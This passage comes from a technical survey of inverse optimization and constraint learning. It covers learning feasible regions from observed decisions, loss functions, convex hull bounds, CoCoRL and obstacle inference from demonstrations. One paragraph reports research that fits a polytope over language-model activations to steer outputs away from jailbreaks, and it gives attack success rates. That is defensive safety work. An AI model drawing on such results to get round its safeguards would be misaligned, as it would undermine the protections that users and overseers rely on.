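The copies also weaken the conclusion about the guidelines. Two of the guidelines keep the dose to nearly all of the target volume within 8 percent of the prescribed dose, so random changes of up to 20 percent could easily push a good plan outside them. No oncologist reviewed the altered plans, and a review might have changed some of the verdicts. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi leave noise and overfitting to future work. *Constraint Inference using Quality-based Robust-inverse Optimization for Radiation Therapy* (Hallett, 2024) later took a robust approach to the same application.

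### Comparison with an ordinary classifier

Separating accepted from rejected cases is a standard machine learning task, but Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi use inverse optimization because they want a model that can produce new decisions as well as judge old ones. A planner needs a convex region to optimize over, and classifiers such as support vector machines make assumptions about the separating surface but rarely about the region it encloses.

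This is a good reason to require convexity, but some classifiers do that too. The convex polytope machine, which Kantchelian and colleagues introduced in 2014, learns several flat sides at once and counts a point as inside only if it is on the inner side of all of them. The inverse model still differs in assuming that x⁰ is optimal, but after the reformulation this only adds one half-space. Classifiers also handle noisy data better, since they usually penalize errors, whereas the inverse model must match every training label. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi suggest that inverse optimization may need less data, but they compared their region only with the clinical guidelines, so this is untested.

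Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, adapted the convex polytope machine to the internal states of language models. They label texts as safe or unsafe, record the model's activations at the end of each, and fit a polytope that contains the safe states and excludes the unsafe ones. As the model writes, an algorithm moves any state outside the polytope back towards it. The average success rate of nine attack methods fell from 12.9 to 0.3 percent on Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 percent on Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 percent on Qwen2-1.5B, with almost no change in scores on a general knowledge test. An ordinary neural network of the same size classified the states slightly better but was less effective for steering, which supports the argument that a region can be useful for more than classification. The method has no formal guarantee,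 and under many attacks it made Ministral's output incoherent. The polytope needed 20 to 30 sides for the best results, while Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, found that two were enough for 12 of 14 categories of harm when they used different features and fitted each category separately. Their tests covered only classification, on data similar to the training data. The number of sides evidently depends on how the states are represented, so there is little reason to treat each side as a separate rule that the model follows.

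## Learning regions from decisions made under changing conditions

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh treat only the best recorded plan as optimal, because they compare all the plans at the same costs. If profits change daily and the workshop always responds well, each plan is the best one for its own day. The data are then pairs (uᵢ, x̂ᵢ), where uᵢ is the context on day i and x̂ᵢ is the decision. The observer treats the forward problem as a model that predicts decisions from contexts, and trains it by adjusting its parameters θ until the predictions fit the data.

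The context can affect the region as well as the costs. If the workshop takes on students in summer, the observer can write the labour limit as b₃ = θ₀ + θ₁u, where u is 1 in summer and 0 otherwise, and learn θ₀ and θ₁.

### Two measures of misfit

Let S(u, θ) be the set of decisions that are optimal in context u under the parameters θ. The prediction loss is the distance from the observed decision to the nearest of them:

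min ‖x̂ − x‖ over all x in S(u, θ).

*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) minimizes the average of its square. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou, 2025) compares it with a suboptimality loss. This loss combines, for instance by adding, how far the observed decision lies outside the model's region and how much worse the decision is than the model's optimum, counted as zero if it is better.

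Suppose the workshop makes (3, 1) at profits of 3 and 2, and a model wrongly sets the labour limit at 5. The model predicts (3, 2), so the prediction loss is 1. The observed plan is feasible under the model but earns 2 less than the predicted one, so the suboptimality loss is 2. If the model sets the labour limit at 3 instead, it predicts (3, 0), and the prediction loss is again 1. The observed plan lies about 0.7 outside this region and earns more than the model's optimum, so the suboptimality loss is about 0.7.

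Ren and colleagues prove that both losses are zero exactly when the observed decision is optimal under the model. When no model fits perfectly, the two losses can be lowest for different models. The suboptimality loss also adds a quantity of goods to an amount of money, so switching currency could change which model fits best.

The choice of loss matters most when the data are noisy. Suppose a workshop makes one good, earns 3 per unit and always produces up to its limit b, but records its output with errors that average zero. Minimizing the squared prediction loss gives the average of the records, which approaches b as the data grow. With the suboptimality loss, each unit by which a record exceeds the estimated limit adds 1 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 3. The estimate that minimizes this loss is a value that three quarters of the records exceed, and more data won't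 correct the bias.

Aswani and colleagues prove that two earlier methods, which minimize measures of suboptimality, converge to wrong values under noise. In one test, the region was known and the observer had to estimate a single cost parameter. The average error from minimizing the squared prediction loss fell from 0.26 with 10 decisions to 0.0009 with 1,000. The earlier methods' errors barely fell and were still about 0.8 and 0.5 with 1,000 decisions.

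Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern when the region was unknown. They trained models on noisy decisions and compared the predictions with the true optimal decisions. As the number of training decisions rose from 100 to 1,000, the error fell from 0.03 to zero (to the precision reported) for the model trained on the prediction loss, and from 0.14 to 0.07 for the model trained on the suboptimality loss.

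### Searching a grid of parameters

Minimizing the squared prediction loss is NP-hard, as Aswani and colleagues show, even if the forward problem is convex. Calculating the loss for one value of θ is much easier. For a fixed θ, strong duality turns optimality into a set of convex conditions, so finding the optimal decisions nearest to the data is a convex problem. This leads to a simple algorithm:

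1. Lay a grid over the possible parameters, fine enough that every possible θ is within a distance δ of a grid point.
2. At each grid point, solve the convex problem to find the average squared distance between the observed decisions and the nearest optimal ones.
3. Keep the grid point with the smallest average.

In a linear program, a tiny change in θ can make the optimal decision jump from one corner of the feasible region to another. The loss then jumps too, and the grid search could miss good values of θ that fall between grid points. Aswani and colleagues therefore let the decisions in step 2 violate feasibility and optimality by a small amount ε, which makes the loss continuous.

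The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With 100 values for each of the workshop's three limits, the observer has to solve a million convex problems. Five unknown parameters would require solving ten billion. Aswani and colleagues recommend the method for at most four or five parameters.

The estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true parameters as the data grow if four conditions hold. The noise must average zero and not depend on the context, the region must be bounded and have an interior, and ties must have probability zero. Any wrong θ must also lead to different decisions in contexts that occur with positive probability.

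This last condition is hard to meet for constraints, because a limit that never binds can take many values without changing any decision. The observer also has to fix the scale of each constraint in advance. The theory allows for unknown constraints, but Aswani and colleagues tested the grid search only on problems where the sole unknown was a parameter of the objective.

### Following gradients through a linear program

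Tan and colleagues avoid the grid by calculating how the loss changes as each parameter changes. The costs, coefficients and limits can all be unknown and depend on the context. The inner level of their formulation solves the linear program for each observed context, and the outer level minimizes the average loss over θ while keeping every observed decision feasible.

That condition is necessary because one of their losses, the objective error, measures only the difference in value between the observed decision and the model's optimum. For example, limits of 1, 4 and 5 also give the workshop a best profit of 11, so the objective error is zero even though these limits rule out the observed plan, (3, 1).

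Training proceeds as follows:

1. Start from some θ and solve the linear program for each context.
2. Compute the average loss and its gradient.
3. Approximate the loss by a quadratic function and the feasibility conditions by linear ones, and solve this simpler problem to find a direction in which to move θ.
4. Choose how far to move in that direction, and repeat.

For the objective error, the gradient in step 2 comes directly from the shadow prices. In the workshop's notation, let x* be the model's optimal plan and z = c·x* − c·x̂ the gap between its profit and the observed one. Then

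∂z/∂bᵢ = λᵢ, ∂z/∂aᵢⱼ = −λᵢx*ⱼ and ∂z/∂cⱼ = x*ⱼ − x̂ⱼ.

With the labour limit wrongly set to 5, x* is (3, 2), z is 2 and the shadow prices are 1, 0 and 2. Lowering the labour limit by 1 therefore closes the gap. Lowering the first machine limit would also reduce the gap but make the observed plan infeasible. Keeping the labour limit at 5 and doubling the labour needed per unit of the second good also makes (3, 1) optimal. The gradient can lead to either explanation, depending on the starting point and on which parameters the observer allows to vary.

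These formulas can fail at degenerate optima, where more constraints meet than are needed to fix the solution and the shadow prices may not be unique. Tan and colleagues also tried differentiating through the steps of the linear programming solver and differentiating the KKT conditions. Those approaches work with other losses but are slower. In a network flow experiment, they took 0.016 to 0.043 seconds per gradient, compared with 0.0004 seconds for the formulas.

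Tan and colleagues' main comparison used 100 synthetic problems, each with 10 decision variables, 36 constraints, six unknown parameters and 20 training contexts. Three versions of the gradient method reduced the training loss almost to zero on 60 to 65 percent of the problems. COBYLA, a standard method that doesn't use gradients, did so on about 30 percent, and random search failed. Because the gradient method still failed on more than a third of the problems, they suggest running it from several starting points.

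The network flow experiment was closer to a practical application. The observer had to learn how each road's cost varied with its length, its toll and the time of day, and how its capacity varied with its length. The gradient methods had lower losses than the alternatives on both the training and test data. Tan and colleagues left noisy decisions to future work.

They also show that a model can fit the observed decisions perfectly and still predict poorly in new contexts. In one example, a model trained on two contexts predicted both decisions exactly but had an average squared decision error of 0.89 in other contexts. The optimal decision of a linear program jumps as the context changes, and decisions from two widely spaced contexts give little information about where the jump is. The most informative pairs of contexts are just on either side of the jump. If an observer of the workshop doesn't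 know how its profits depend on the season, the most useful decisions are the last (3, 1) before the switch to (1, 3) and the first (1, 3) after it.

### Reshaping a simple set

Instead of learning each constraint separately, Ren and colleagues learn the region as a whole. They assume that the objective is linear and that the observer knows the costs. The region is a transformed copy of a simple set Z, such as a box or a ball:

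X(u) = {A(u)z + b(u) : z in Z}.

Here the matrix A(u) stretches, rotates or flattens Z, and the vector b(u) shifts it, whereas in earlier sections A and b were the constraint coefficients and limits. Each entry of A(u) and b(u) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the context variables, and the observer learns the weights.

In most of their experiments, Z is a simplex, the set of nonnegative vectors z whose entries sum to 1. If z has p entries, the region is the convex hull of p points, which move as the context changes. Since the objective is linear, at least one of these points is always optimal, so the model amounts to choosing the plan with the lowest objective value from p candidates.

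This allows the model to reproduce jumps in the best decision. Ren and colleagues give the example of two generators that share a fixed demand. The cheaper one supplies all of it, so the best decision jumps when the other becomes cheaper. A model with a quadratic cost and no constraints can't reproduce this, because its predictions change linearly with the context, as in ordinary linear regression.

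A model can need very few candidate plans to predict decisions. As long as both goods earn a profit, the workshop makes (3, 1) or (1, 3), or is indifferent among all the plans on the line segment between them. A region containing only that segment would predict the workshop's decisions perfectly, but it excludes (1, 1), (3, 0) and most of the other plans the workshop could carry out.

Training is difficult because the unknown A multiplies an unknown point z for each observed decision. Ren and colleagues use block coordinate descent, a technique that Gupta and Zhang have also applied to inverse optimization. It updates one group of unknowns at a time:

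1. Hold A fixed and solve a convex problem for b, the points z and the shadow prices.
2. Use the dual variables of that problem to calculate how the loss would change with A, and move A a short way in the direction that reduces it.
3. Repeat until the loss stops falling.

The loss never rises from one round to the next, so it settles at a value, but that value may be far above the minimum. The algorithm gets stuck especially easily when the loss has sharp bends. To smooth them, Ren and colleagues allow violations of the equations that contain A and add a penalty for them to the loss. The penalty's weight starts at 1 and doubles whenever the violations have almost stopped changing, so the violations eventually shrink towards zero.

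In a noise-free test where a perfect fit was possible, smoothing cut the average training loss from 1.90 to 0.00025 for models trained on the prediction loss, and from 0.03 to less than 0.001 for models trained on the suboptimality loss. Ren and colleagues explain the second group's lower loss before smoothing by showing that the suboptimality loss is already a smoothed version of the prediction loss. When the data are noisy, the prediction loss is statistically safer but harder to minimize without smoothing.

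If A is a single nonnegative number, the model can only resize and shift Z. Treating the product of that number and z as one unknown then makes the problem convex, so a standard solver finds the best fit within this restricted model.

Another of their noise-free tests shows that a model can fit perfectly while omitting much of the true region. The decision maker chose five quantities to minimize a linear cost, and the amounts by which these quantities differed from 1 could add up to no more than a fixed total. Models with four corners predicted poorly, but models with five or six had zero loss on both training and test data. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the true region having five corners, but a region of this shape has ten, two for each variable. Only five of them could be optimal in this test because all the costs were positive. The five-corner model omits the other five, so it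 would fail if some of the costs became negative.

### A power system with unknown constraints

Ren and colleagues also simulated a power system with five regions, three power plants and five transmission lines. An operator meets the demand in every region at the lowest generating cost, subject to limits on the plants and lines. The context is the plants' costs and the regions' demands. The observer knows the costs and sees how much each plant produces, but doesn't know any of the constraints or see the flows on the lines.

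They trained each model on 100 decisions and tested it on 200 others. The table shows most of their results. The true suboptimality loss measures how infeasible and how costly the predicted decisions would be in the real system.

| Method | Corners | Loss used in training | Prediction loss on test data | True suboptimality loss | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed descent | 3 | Prediction | 3.20 | 0.83 | 569 |
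| Smoothed descent | 3 | Suboptimality | 5.50 | 2.45 | 431 |
| Smoothed descent | 6 | Prediction | 1.91 | 0.51 | 1,160 |
| Smoothed descent | 6 | Suboptimality | 1.50 | 0.42 | 754 |
| Smoothed descent | 9 | Prediction | 1.58 | 0.69 | 592 |
| Smoothed descent | 9 | Suboptimality | 1.61 | 0.50 | 591 |
| Resizing and shifting only | 3 | Prediction | 3.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Resizing and shifting only | 3 | Suboptimality | 10.75 | 7.72 | 0.15 |
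| Quadratic cost, no constraints | – | Prediction | 2.58 | 0.63 | 2.54 |
| General solver | 6 | Suboptimality | 7.76 | 4.96 | 1,800 |

The best prediction loss, 1.50, came from using the specialized algorithm to train a six-corner model on the suboptimality loss. With the same model and loss, Gurobi, a general-purpose commercial solver, had reached only 7.76 when it hit its 1,800-second limit.

The case for learning a region instead of a cost is weaker. Ren and colleagues write that learning a quadratic cost was significantly inferior to the other methods, but its prediction loss of 2.58 was lower than that of every three-corner model. A region with too few corners can evidently predict worse than linear regression. Increasing the number of corners from three to six improved prediction a great deal, but increasing it from six to nine improved prediction with only one of the two training losses.

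The ranking of the models also depends on the measure. When trained on prediction loss, the model that could only resize and shift its region had a poor prediction loss of 3.36 but the lowest true suboptimality loss of all, 0.34. Its predictions were often far from what the operator did, but they would have been relatively cheap and close to feasible. Someone who wants workable plans might prefer this model, which took a third of a second to train.

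### A network with a missing line

In a second experiment on the same system, the observer knows the plants, the demands and the capacity of any line, but not which regions the lines connect. Five regions allow 10 possible lines, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible networks. Ren and colleagues represent each possible line with binary variables and solve a mixed-integer linear program to find the network that best fits the operator's decisions.

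The learned network reproduced all the training decisions with zero loss, but it has four lines and the true one has five. Since no network could fit better, the optimization didn't cause the error. The fifth line was probably missed because the lines were rarely full. If no line is ever full, every connected network can carry power from any plant to any region, so the cheapest way to meet total demand is the same in all of them. A network with four lines, the fewest that can connect five regions, would then fit the decisions as well as the true one.

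The error would matter if a line failed. Five lines between five regions must form at least one loop, so the true network has at least one line that could fail without cutting off any region. A four-line network that connects all five regions has no loop, so losing any line would split it in two. The learned network could predict the operator's decisions perfectly in normal conditions and still be wrong about what happens after a failure. To tell the two networks apart, the observer would need decisions made when lines were full or out of service, or other data such as the flows or prices in each region.

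Solving the mixed-integer program took 23.5 seconds. Ren and colleagues estimate that the grid search of Aswani and colleagues would take about 45 minutes, at 2.64 seconds for each of the 1,024 networks. But the grid search would also calculate the loss of every network, so the observer could find all the networks that fit the data perfectly and see which lines can't be determined from the decisions.

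## Guaranteed inner and outer bounds on a convex region

The learned power network fitted every observed decision but was missing a line. An observer who must avoid such errors can classify plans as certainly possible, certainly impossible or undetermined by the data, instead of trying to recover the whole region. When the region is convex and the costs are known, this classification takes very little mathematics.

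### Deriving the bounds

Suppose an observer has seen k decisions, x̂₁ to x̂ₖ, and knows that each x̂ᵢ was the best plan at profits cᵢ. As before, a convex feasible region must contain the convex hull of these decisions, so the hull is an inner approximation of the region.

Since x̂ᵢ was the best plan at profits cᵢ, every feasible plan x also satisfies

cᵢ·x ≤ cᵢ·x̂ᵢ.

The plans that satisfy all k of these inequalities form an outer approximation. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh compared all their decisions at the same costs, so they had only one such half-space. Each new set of profits adds another half-space.

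Before using the bounds, the observer should check that every decision satisfies the inequalities from all the others. For example, (1, 3) passes against (3, 1) because, at profits of 3 and 2, it earns 9, which is less than the 11 from (3, 1). If a decision fails this check, no fixed region of any shape can explain the data. Either the decision maker chose badly, the observer has the wrong profits, or a limit has changed.

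If every decision passes, neither bound can be improved without further assumptions. The hull and the outer approximation are both convex regions in which every observed decision is optimal, so either could be the true region. Any plan outside the hull but inside the outer approximation might therefore be possible or impossible.

### The workshop's bounds

The workshop makes (3, 1) at profits of 3 and 2, and (1, 3) at profits of 2 and 3. Suppose the observer also knows that it can stand idle, at (0, 0), and can't make negative quantities. The inner approximation is then the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 3), which has an area of 4. The outer approximation is

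3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 11, 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 11 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

Its corners are (0, 0), (3⅔, 0), (2.2, 2.2) and (0, 3⅔), and its area is about 8.07. The true region has an area of 7.

The plan (2.1, 2.1) is infeasible because it needs 4.2 units of labour and the workshop has only 4. But the observed decisions don't rule it out, because it would earn 10.5 at either set of profits, less than the workshop actually earned. Observing the workshop's choice on a day when the two goods earned nearly the same would rule it out. If the first good earned r times as much as the second, with r a little above 1, the workshop would choose (3, 1), and every feasible plan would satisfy rx₁ + x₂ ≤ 3r + 1. This excludes (2.1, 2.1) whenever r is below about 1.22, whereas r was 1.5 at the original profits.

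The table shows how both bounds improve as the observer adds decisions.

| Decisions added, in turn | Inner area | Outer area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8.07 |
| Any best plan at profits of 1 and 1 | 4 | 7.67 |
| (3, 0) at profits of 3 and −1, and (0, 3) at −1 and 3 | 7 | 7.22 |
| Any best plan at profits of 1 and 0, and any at 0 and 1 | 7 | 7 |

The inner approximation is complete once the observer has seen every corner of the region. To be complete, the outer approximation needs a decision for every side, made at profits exactly perpendicular to that side. Profits that vary continuously will almost never be perpendicular to a side, but nearly perpendicular profits leave only a thin area undetermined.

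An assumption can sometimes replace the missing decisions. If the workshop can always make less of a good than it did before, (3, 0) and (0, 3) must be feasible, and the inner area rises from 4 to 7 without any new data. The assumption would be wrong for a workshop with a contract to deliver a minimum quantity.

### Which bound to use

The inner approximation is useful for choosing plans safely, because the workshop can carry out any plan inside the triangle. The outer approximation is useful for proving that a plan is impossible. If a customer wants 2 units of the first good and 3 of the second, the observer can refuse the order, because that plan would earn 12 at profits of 3 and 2. Neither bound works for the other purpose, since the triangle excludes (3, 0), which the workshop can make, and the outer approximation includes (2.1, 2.1), which it can't.

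Together the bounds also limit how much profit an observer can lose by choosing a plan from the inner approximation. If the profits change to 3 and −1, the best plan in the triangle is (3, 1), which earns 8, and no plan in the outer approximation earns more than 11, so the observer loses at most 3. The actual loss is 1, because the true best plan, (3, 0), earns 9.

Every convex region between the two bounds fits the data equally well, so how conservative to be depends on which error is worse. Choosing the hull means rejecting many feasible decisions to avoid allowing a single infeasible one. With many variables, the hull can be a tiny fraction of the true region. Suppose a factory makes ten goods, each with its own limit, and the observer has seen it make nothing and, on separate occasions, the maximum amount of each good alone. The hull of those eleven plans takes up about one part in 3.6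 million of the true region's volume.

### When the assumptions fail

The inner approximation remains valid even if the observed decisions are feasible but not optimal. To construct the outer approximation, the observer has to know how far from optimal each decision could be. If each decision earned within ε of the best, the inequality becomes cᵢ·x ≤ cᵢ·x̂ᵢ + ε. With ε = 1 for both of the workshop's decisions, the outer area grows from 8.07 to 9.6.

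An infeasible decision in the records makes the inner approximation invalid. Suppose the records include (3, 2) from a day when a neighbour lent the workshop an extra worker. The hull then contains (2, 2.5), halfway between (3, 2) and (1, 3), which is infeasible because it needs 4.5 units of labour. The outer approximation remains valid in this case. At profits of 3 and 2, the borrowed labour raises the bound on profit from 11 to 13, which is looser but still true.

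If the region isn't convex, averages of feasible plans may be infeasible. A robot that has safely passed a pillar on the left and on the right would hit it if it followed the average of the two paths, so guaranteed sets for such obstacles must be built another way. The outer approximation doesn't require convexity, because the best feasible plan is at least as good as every other one whatever the shape of the region. Chan and colleagues note that the earliest inverse methods relied on this inequality, mostly for integer and network problems, where the number of plans to compare can be finite.

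### Safe behaviour when the rewards are unknown

The inner approximation doesn't use the costs, so it is useful when each expert has a different and unknown goal. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner and colleagues use this property to build a reinforcement learning method called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). They assume that all the experts obey the same safety constraints.

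A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected features are the expected discounted totals of certain quantities under that policy, such as time spent speeding or too close to another car. Each safety constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals. The observer knows the features but not the weights, the limits or the number of constraints. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, assuming a weighted sum loses no generality, because the observer can use the occupancy measure as the features.

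The feasible region is convex because randomly mixing two feasible behaviors gives another feasible one. Suppose one driver speeds 20 percent of the time but never tailgates, and another tailgates 20 percent of the time but never speeds. Someone who tosses a coin before each trip to choose which driver to imitate will, on average, do each 10 percent of the time. If both drivers stay within a limit on a weighted sum of expected features, so does the mixture, because its expected features are the average of theirs. The guarantee covers only averages over many trips, so a single trip could still involve far more speeding.

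CoCoRL has three steps:

1. Calculate or estimate the expected features of each demonstrated policy.
2. Construct the convex hull of these points and describe it by linear inequalities.
3. Use a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm to find the best policy for a new reward, with those inequalities as the constraints.

Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the convex hull of the demonstrations is safe if the demonstrated policies are. The experts need not be optimal, and their rewards can take any form. No larger set has the same guarantee, because the true safe set could be the hull itself.

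With many demonstrations, the hull may have too many sides to handle. The algorithm starts from one demonstration and repeatedly adds the one furthest outside the current hull, stopping when the rest are close enough to the hull. Leaving out demonstrations doesn't affect safety because it only shrinks the hull.

### What optimal demonstrations add

If each demonstration is exactly optimal for some linear reward, Lindner and colleagues can also identify policies that are certainly unsafe. They need at least two demonstrations to differ in value under each expert's reward, which excludes experts who are indifferent to everything. A policy is then unsafe if its features lie beyond one demonstration as seen from the others, that is, if they have the form

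x̂ᵢ + Σⱼ αⱼ(x̂ᵢ − x̂ⱼ), with every αⱼ positive and the sum over all j other than i.

The workshop example shows how much an observer loses by not knowing the profits. The observer can still rule out the plan (3.5, 1). If the workshop could make it, (3, 1) would lie strictly inside the triangle formed by (3.5, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 3), and could be the best plan only if both goods made zero profit. But the observer can no longer rule out (3, 3), or even (100, 100). With either plan available, (3, 1) would still be best if the first good made a profit and the second an equal loss. The inner approximation is the same triangle as before, but the outer one is now unbounded.

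Optimal demonstrations also guarantee that the hull eventually becomes large enough. Suppose the rewards are linear and future rewards come from the same distribution as the experts' rewards. The hull then contains an optimal policy for a new reward with probability at least 1 − δ after

k ≥ log(δ/v) / log(1 − δ/v)

demonstrations, where v is an upper bound on the number of corners of the true safe set. For 5 corners and δ = 0.05, this is 459 demonstrations. For 100 corners it is about 15,200, and the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features.

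Lindner and colleagues give a similar formula for experts who only tend to choose better policies. In the proof, they assume each corner has a positive probability of appearing exactly, which is wrong if the experts choose from a continuous range of policies. In that case, the loss from using the hull should still shrink towards zero, but it won't reach zero after finitely many demonstrations.

Estimation error matters too, because an observer usually has only a sample of trajectories from each policy. Lindner and colleagues prove that with enough trajectories, policies in the estimated hull exceed no limit by more than ε, with high probability. Their formula for the number of trajectories appears to be wrong, because the proof leaves out squares in a standard inequality. Hoeffding's inequality gives

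log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

trajectories per policy, where n is the number of constraints and γ is the discount factor, if the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. With 4 constraints, 100 policies, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, an allowance of 0.1 on totals that can reach 10 requires about 45,000 trajectories per policy. An allowance of 1 requires about 450.

An observer who can't accept any violation can shrink the hull to allow for measurement errors. If the outputs of two plants are measured as 1 and 3, each to within 0.2, every output from 1.2 to 2.8 is certainly between the true values. If the errors could be as large as 1.2, no output would certainly be between them, and this guaranteed hull would be empty. The same idea works with more features, but it then takes a lot of computation and can be too cautious to be useful.

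### Tests of CoCoRL

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on grids of 100 cells, with rewards in 20 of them and limits on visits to another 10. Over 100 random grids, it always returned safe policies and approached the best safe performance as the number of demonstrations grew. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning produced unsafe policies, including one that was given the experts' true rewards and had to learn only a shared penalty.

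A simpler alternative is to store the demonstrated policies and choose the best one for each new reward. This did exactly as well as CoCoRL while the environment stayed the same. But in an environment without the random movements present in training, the stored policies became unsafe. CoCoRL remained safe because it constrains the features rather than the actions and finds a new policy for the new environment.

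The second test was a driving simulation at a four-way intersection. Under its four constraints, the car could speed in at most 20 percent of steps, drive too close to other cars in at most 20 percent, leave the road in at most 10 percent and collide in at most 5 percent. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe, and they performed well after about 200 demonstrations. Both results held when the demonstrations contained only left and right turns and the new task was to go straight, and when the other drivers became more aggressive. The penalties from inverse reinforcement learning usually prevented crashes but allowed speeding and driving too close to other cars.

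With few demonstrations, the optimizer sometimes found no policy in the hull. The car then stopped before the intersection and received no reward, which accounts for part of its safety record.

The success at going straight also depended on the choice of features. The simulator recorded nine, including one for completing each manoeuvre, but Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only the four that the true constraints limited. None of the demonstrations went straight, so if the hull had included the feature for going straight, its value would have been zero throughout, and CoCoRL would have forbidden the manoeuvre. The method can therefore learn how much speeding is acceptable, but someone has to choose features that include speeding and leave out direction. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that they assume suitable features and safe demonstrations.

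### Predicting decisions under an unknown region

The same bounds can help to predict decisions before the region is fully known. Jabbari, Rogers and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Rational Behavior*, study a learner who knows a fixed linear objective but not the region, a polytope. Each day the following happens:

1. The learner sees one additional constraint that applies only that day.
2. The learner predicts the best plan that satisfies both the unknown constraints and the new one.
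3. The learner sees the true best plan, and any difference counts as a mistake.

An adversary may choose both the region and the daily constraints. A mistake bound limits the total number of mistakes on every sequence, however long.

Suppose the workshop always earns 3 per unit of the first good and 2 per unit of the second, but a part for the first good is sometimes scarce. It normally makes (3, 1). When it has parts for only 2 units of the first good, it makes (2, 2), and when it has parts for only 1.5 units, it makes (1.5, 2.5). These three plans lie on a line, and Jabbari and colleagues prove that three optimal plans on one line lie on the same edge of the region, provided that the constraints are in general position. The learner now knows that this edge lies on the line x₁ + x₂ = 4 and that the plans between (1.5, 2.5) and (3, 1) are feasible, but not how far the edge extends.

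The LearnEdge algorithm finds the ends of each edge by a kind of binary search. It divides each line it has identified into a feasible part, an infeasible part and uncertain intervals between them. If it predicts a plan that would have earned more than the true best plan, the predicted plan must be infeasible, and so is everything beyond it on that line. If the true plan is better than the prediction, the feasible part extends at least as far as the true plan. The algorithm chooses its predictions so that either mistake removes at least half of an uncertain interval.

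Halving could continue forever, so Jabbari and colleagues assume that each coordinate of every corner can be written in N binary digits. An interval shorter than 2⁻ᴺ can then contain at most one possible endpoint. This makes the total number of mistakes at most proportional to EN log d, where E is the number of edges and d is the number of variables.

This assumption is necessary with three or more variables. The adversary can keep two edges whose endpoints are uncertain and choose each day's constraint to pass through the midpoints of both uncertainty intervals. If the learner predicts the midpoint with the higher objective value, the adversary makes it infeasible, so the other midpoint is optimal. If the learner predicts anything else, the adversary makes the higher-value midpoint feasible, so that midpoint is optimal. The learner is wrong every day, yet some region is still consistent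 with all the answers. This can continue for about N days with N digits of precision, so unlimited precision would allow infinitely many mistakes.

With two variables, each edge is a whole side of the region, and three points determine its line. Two neighbouring lines then determine the corner where they meet, so no binary search is needed. The learner makes at most 3m + 1 mistakes on a region with m constraints, whatever the precision.

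If the daily constraints are random draws from a fixed distribution, the learner can treat the convex hull of past decisions as the region. Jabbari and colleagues call this algorithm LearnHull. It never predicts an infeasible plan, and its predictions are wrong only when the true plan lies outside the hull. For a region with E edges, the chance of this on day t is at most 2E/t, with no limit on precision needed. The bound holds because each edge can contain at most two of the t decisions that lie outside the hull of the others, and today's decision is equally likely to be any of the t. For the workshop's five edges, the chance is at most 1 percent on day 1,000, and the expected number of mistakes up to then is at most about 75.

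But the number of edges can be very large. If ten goods each have their own limit, the region has only 20 sides but 5,120 edges. Jabbari and colleagues describe another algorithm that each day picks a random region from all those consistent with past observations and predicts the best plan in it. Its expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to dmN, where m is the number of sides, and a similar bound holds when the objective is also unknown. However, the algorithm must track exponentially many regions, and Jabbari and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could do as well.

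## Learning safe sets from demonstrated trajectories

Convex hull bounds don't work for obstacles such as the pillar, so roboticists need another way to infer which states are safe. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) does this by examining the routes an expert could have taken but didn't.

The observer has demonstrations of several tasks, with different starts and goals but the same unknown unsafe set. The observer also knows the objective the expert minimizes, such as path length, and the other constraints, which are the start, the goal, the way the robot moves (its dynamics) and the limits of its controls. If a demonstration was optimal, every trajectory that satisfies the known constraints and has a lower objective value than the demonstration must touch the unsafe set, or the expert would have taken it. The same reasoning ruled out the workshop's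 plan (3, 2). But a trajectory passes through many states, and the observer doesn't know which of them are unsafe.

To keep track of the possibilities, the observer divides the space into cells and gives each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The data then impose two kinds of condition:

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration
Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory

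Each solution of this integer program is an unsafe set that explains the demonstrations, and the program usually has many solutions. To find the cells that are unsafe in all of them, the observer takes each cell in turn, requires it to be safe and solves the program again. If the program then has no solution, the cell is certainly unsafe.

### A detour on a small grid

Suppose a robot moves on a grid with four columns and three rows. It moves one cell at a time, sideways, up or down, and each move costs 1. Each cell is written as (column, row), and the unsafe cells are (2, 2) and (3, 2), in the middle row.

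The expert goes from (1, 2) to (4, 2) via the top row in five moves. The only shorter route is the direct one through (2, 2) and (3, 2), which takes three, so at least one of those cells must be unsafe. The 12 cells allow 4,096 possible unsafe sets. The six cells on the expert's path are safe, which leaves 64 sets, and the shorter route eliminates the 16 in which both middle cells are safe.

The expert then goes from (2, 3) to (2, 1). The direct route through (2, 2) takes two moves, but the expert takes four, going through the first column. Since (2, 2) is the only cell on the direct route that could be unsafe, it must be unsafe, and eight possible sets remain. A similar trip from (3, 3) to (3, 1), through the fourth column, shows whether each of the other three cells is safe.

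Chou and colleagues give a larger example, a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe set and diagonal moves. After four demonstrations, the safe cells alone left 256 possible unsafe sets, and adding the lower-cost routes reduced the number to three. More demonstrations would not help, because the three sets differ in two cells and no task has a lower-cost route through only one of them.

### Sampling cheaper trajectories

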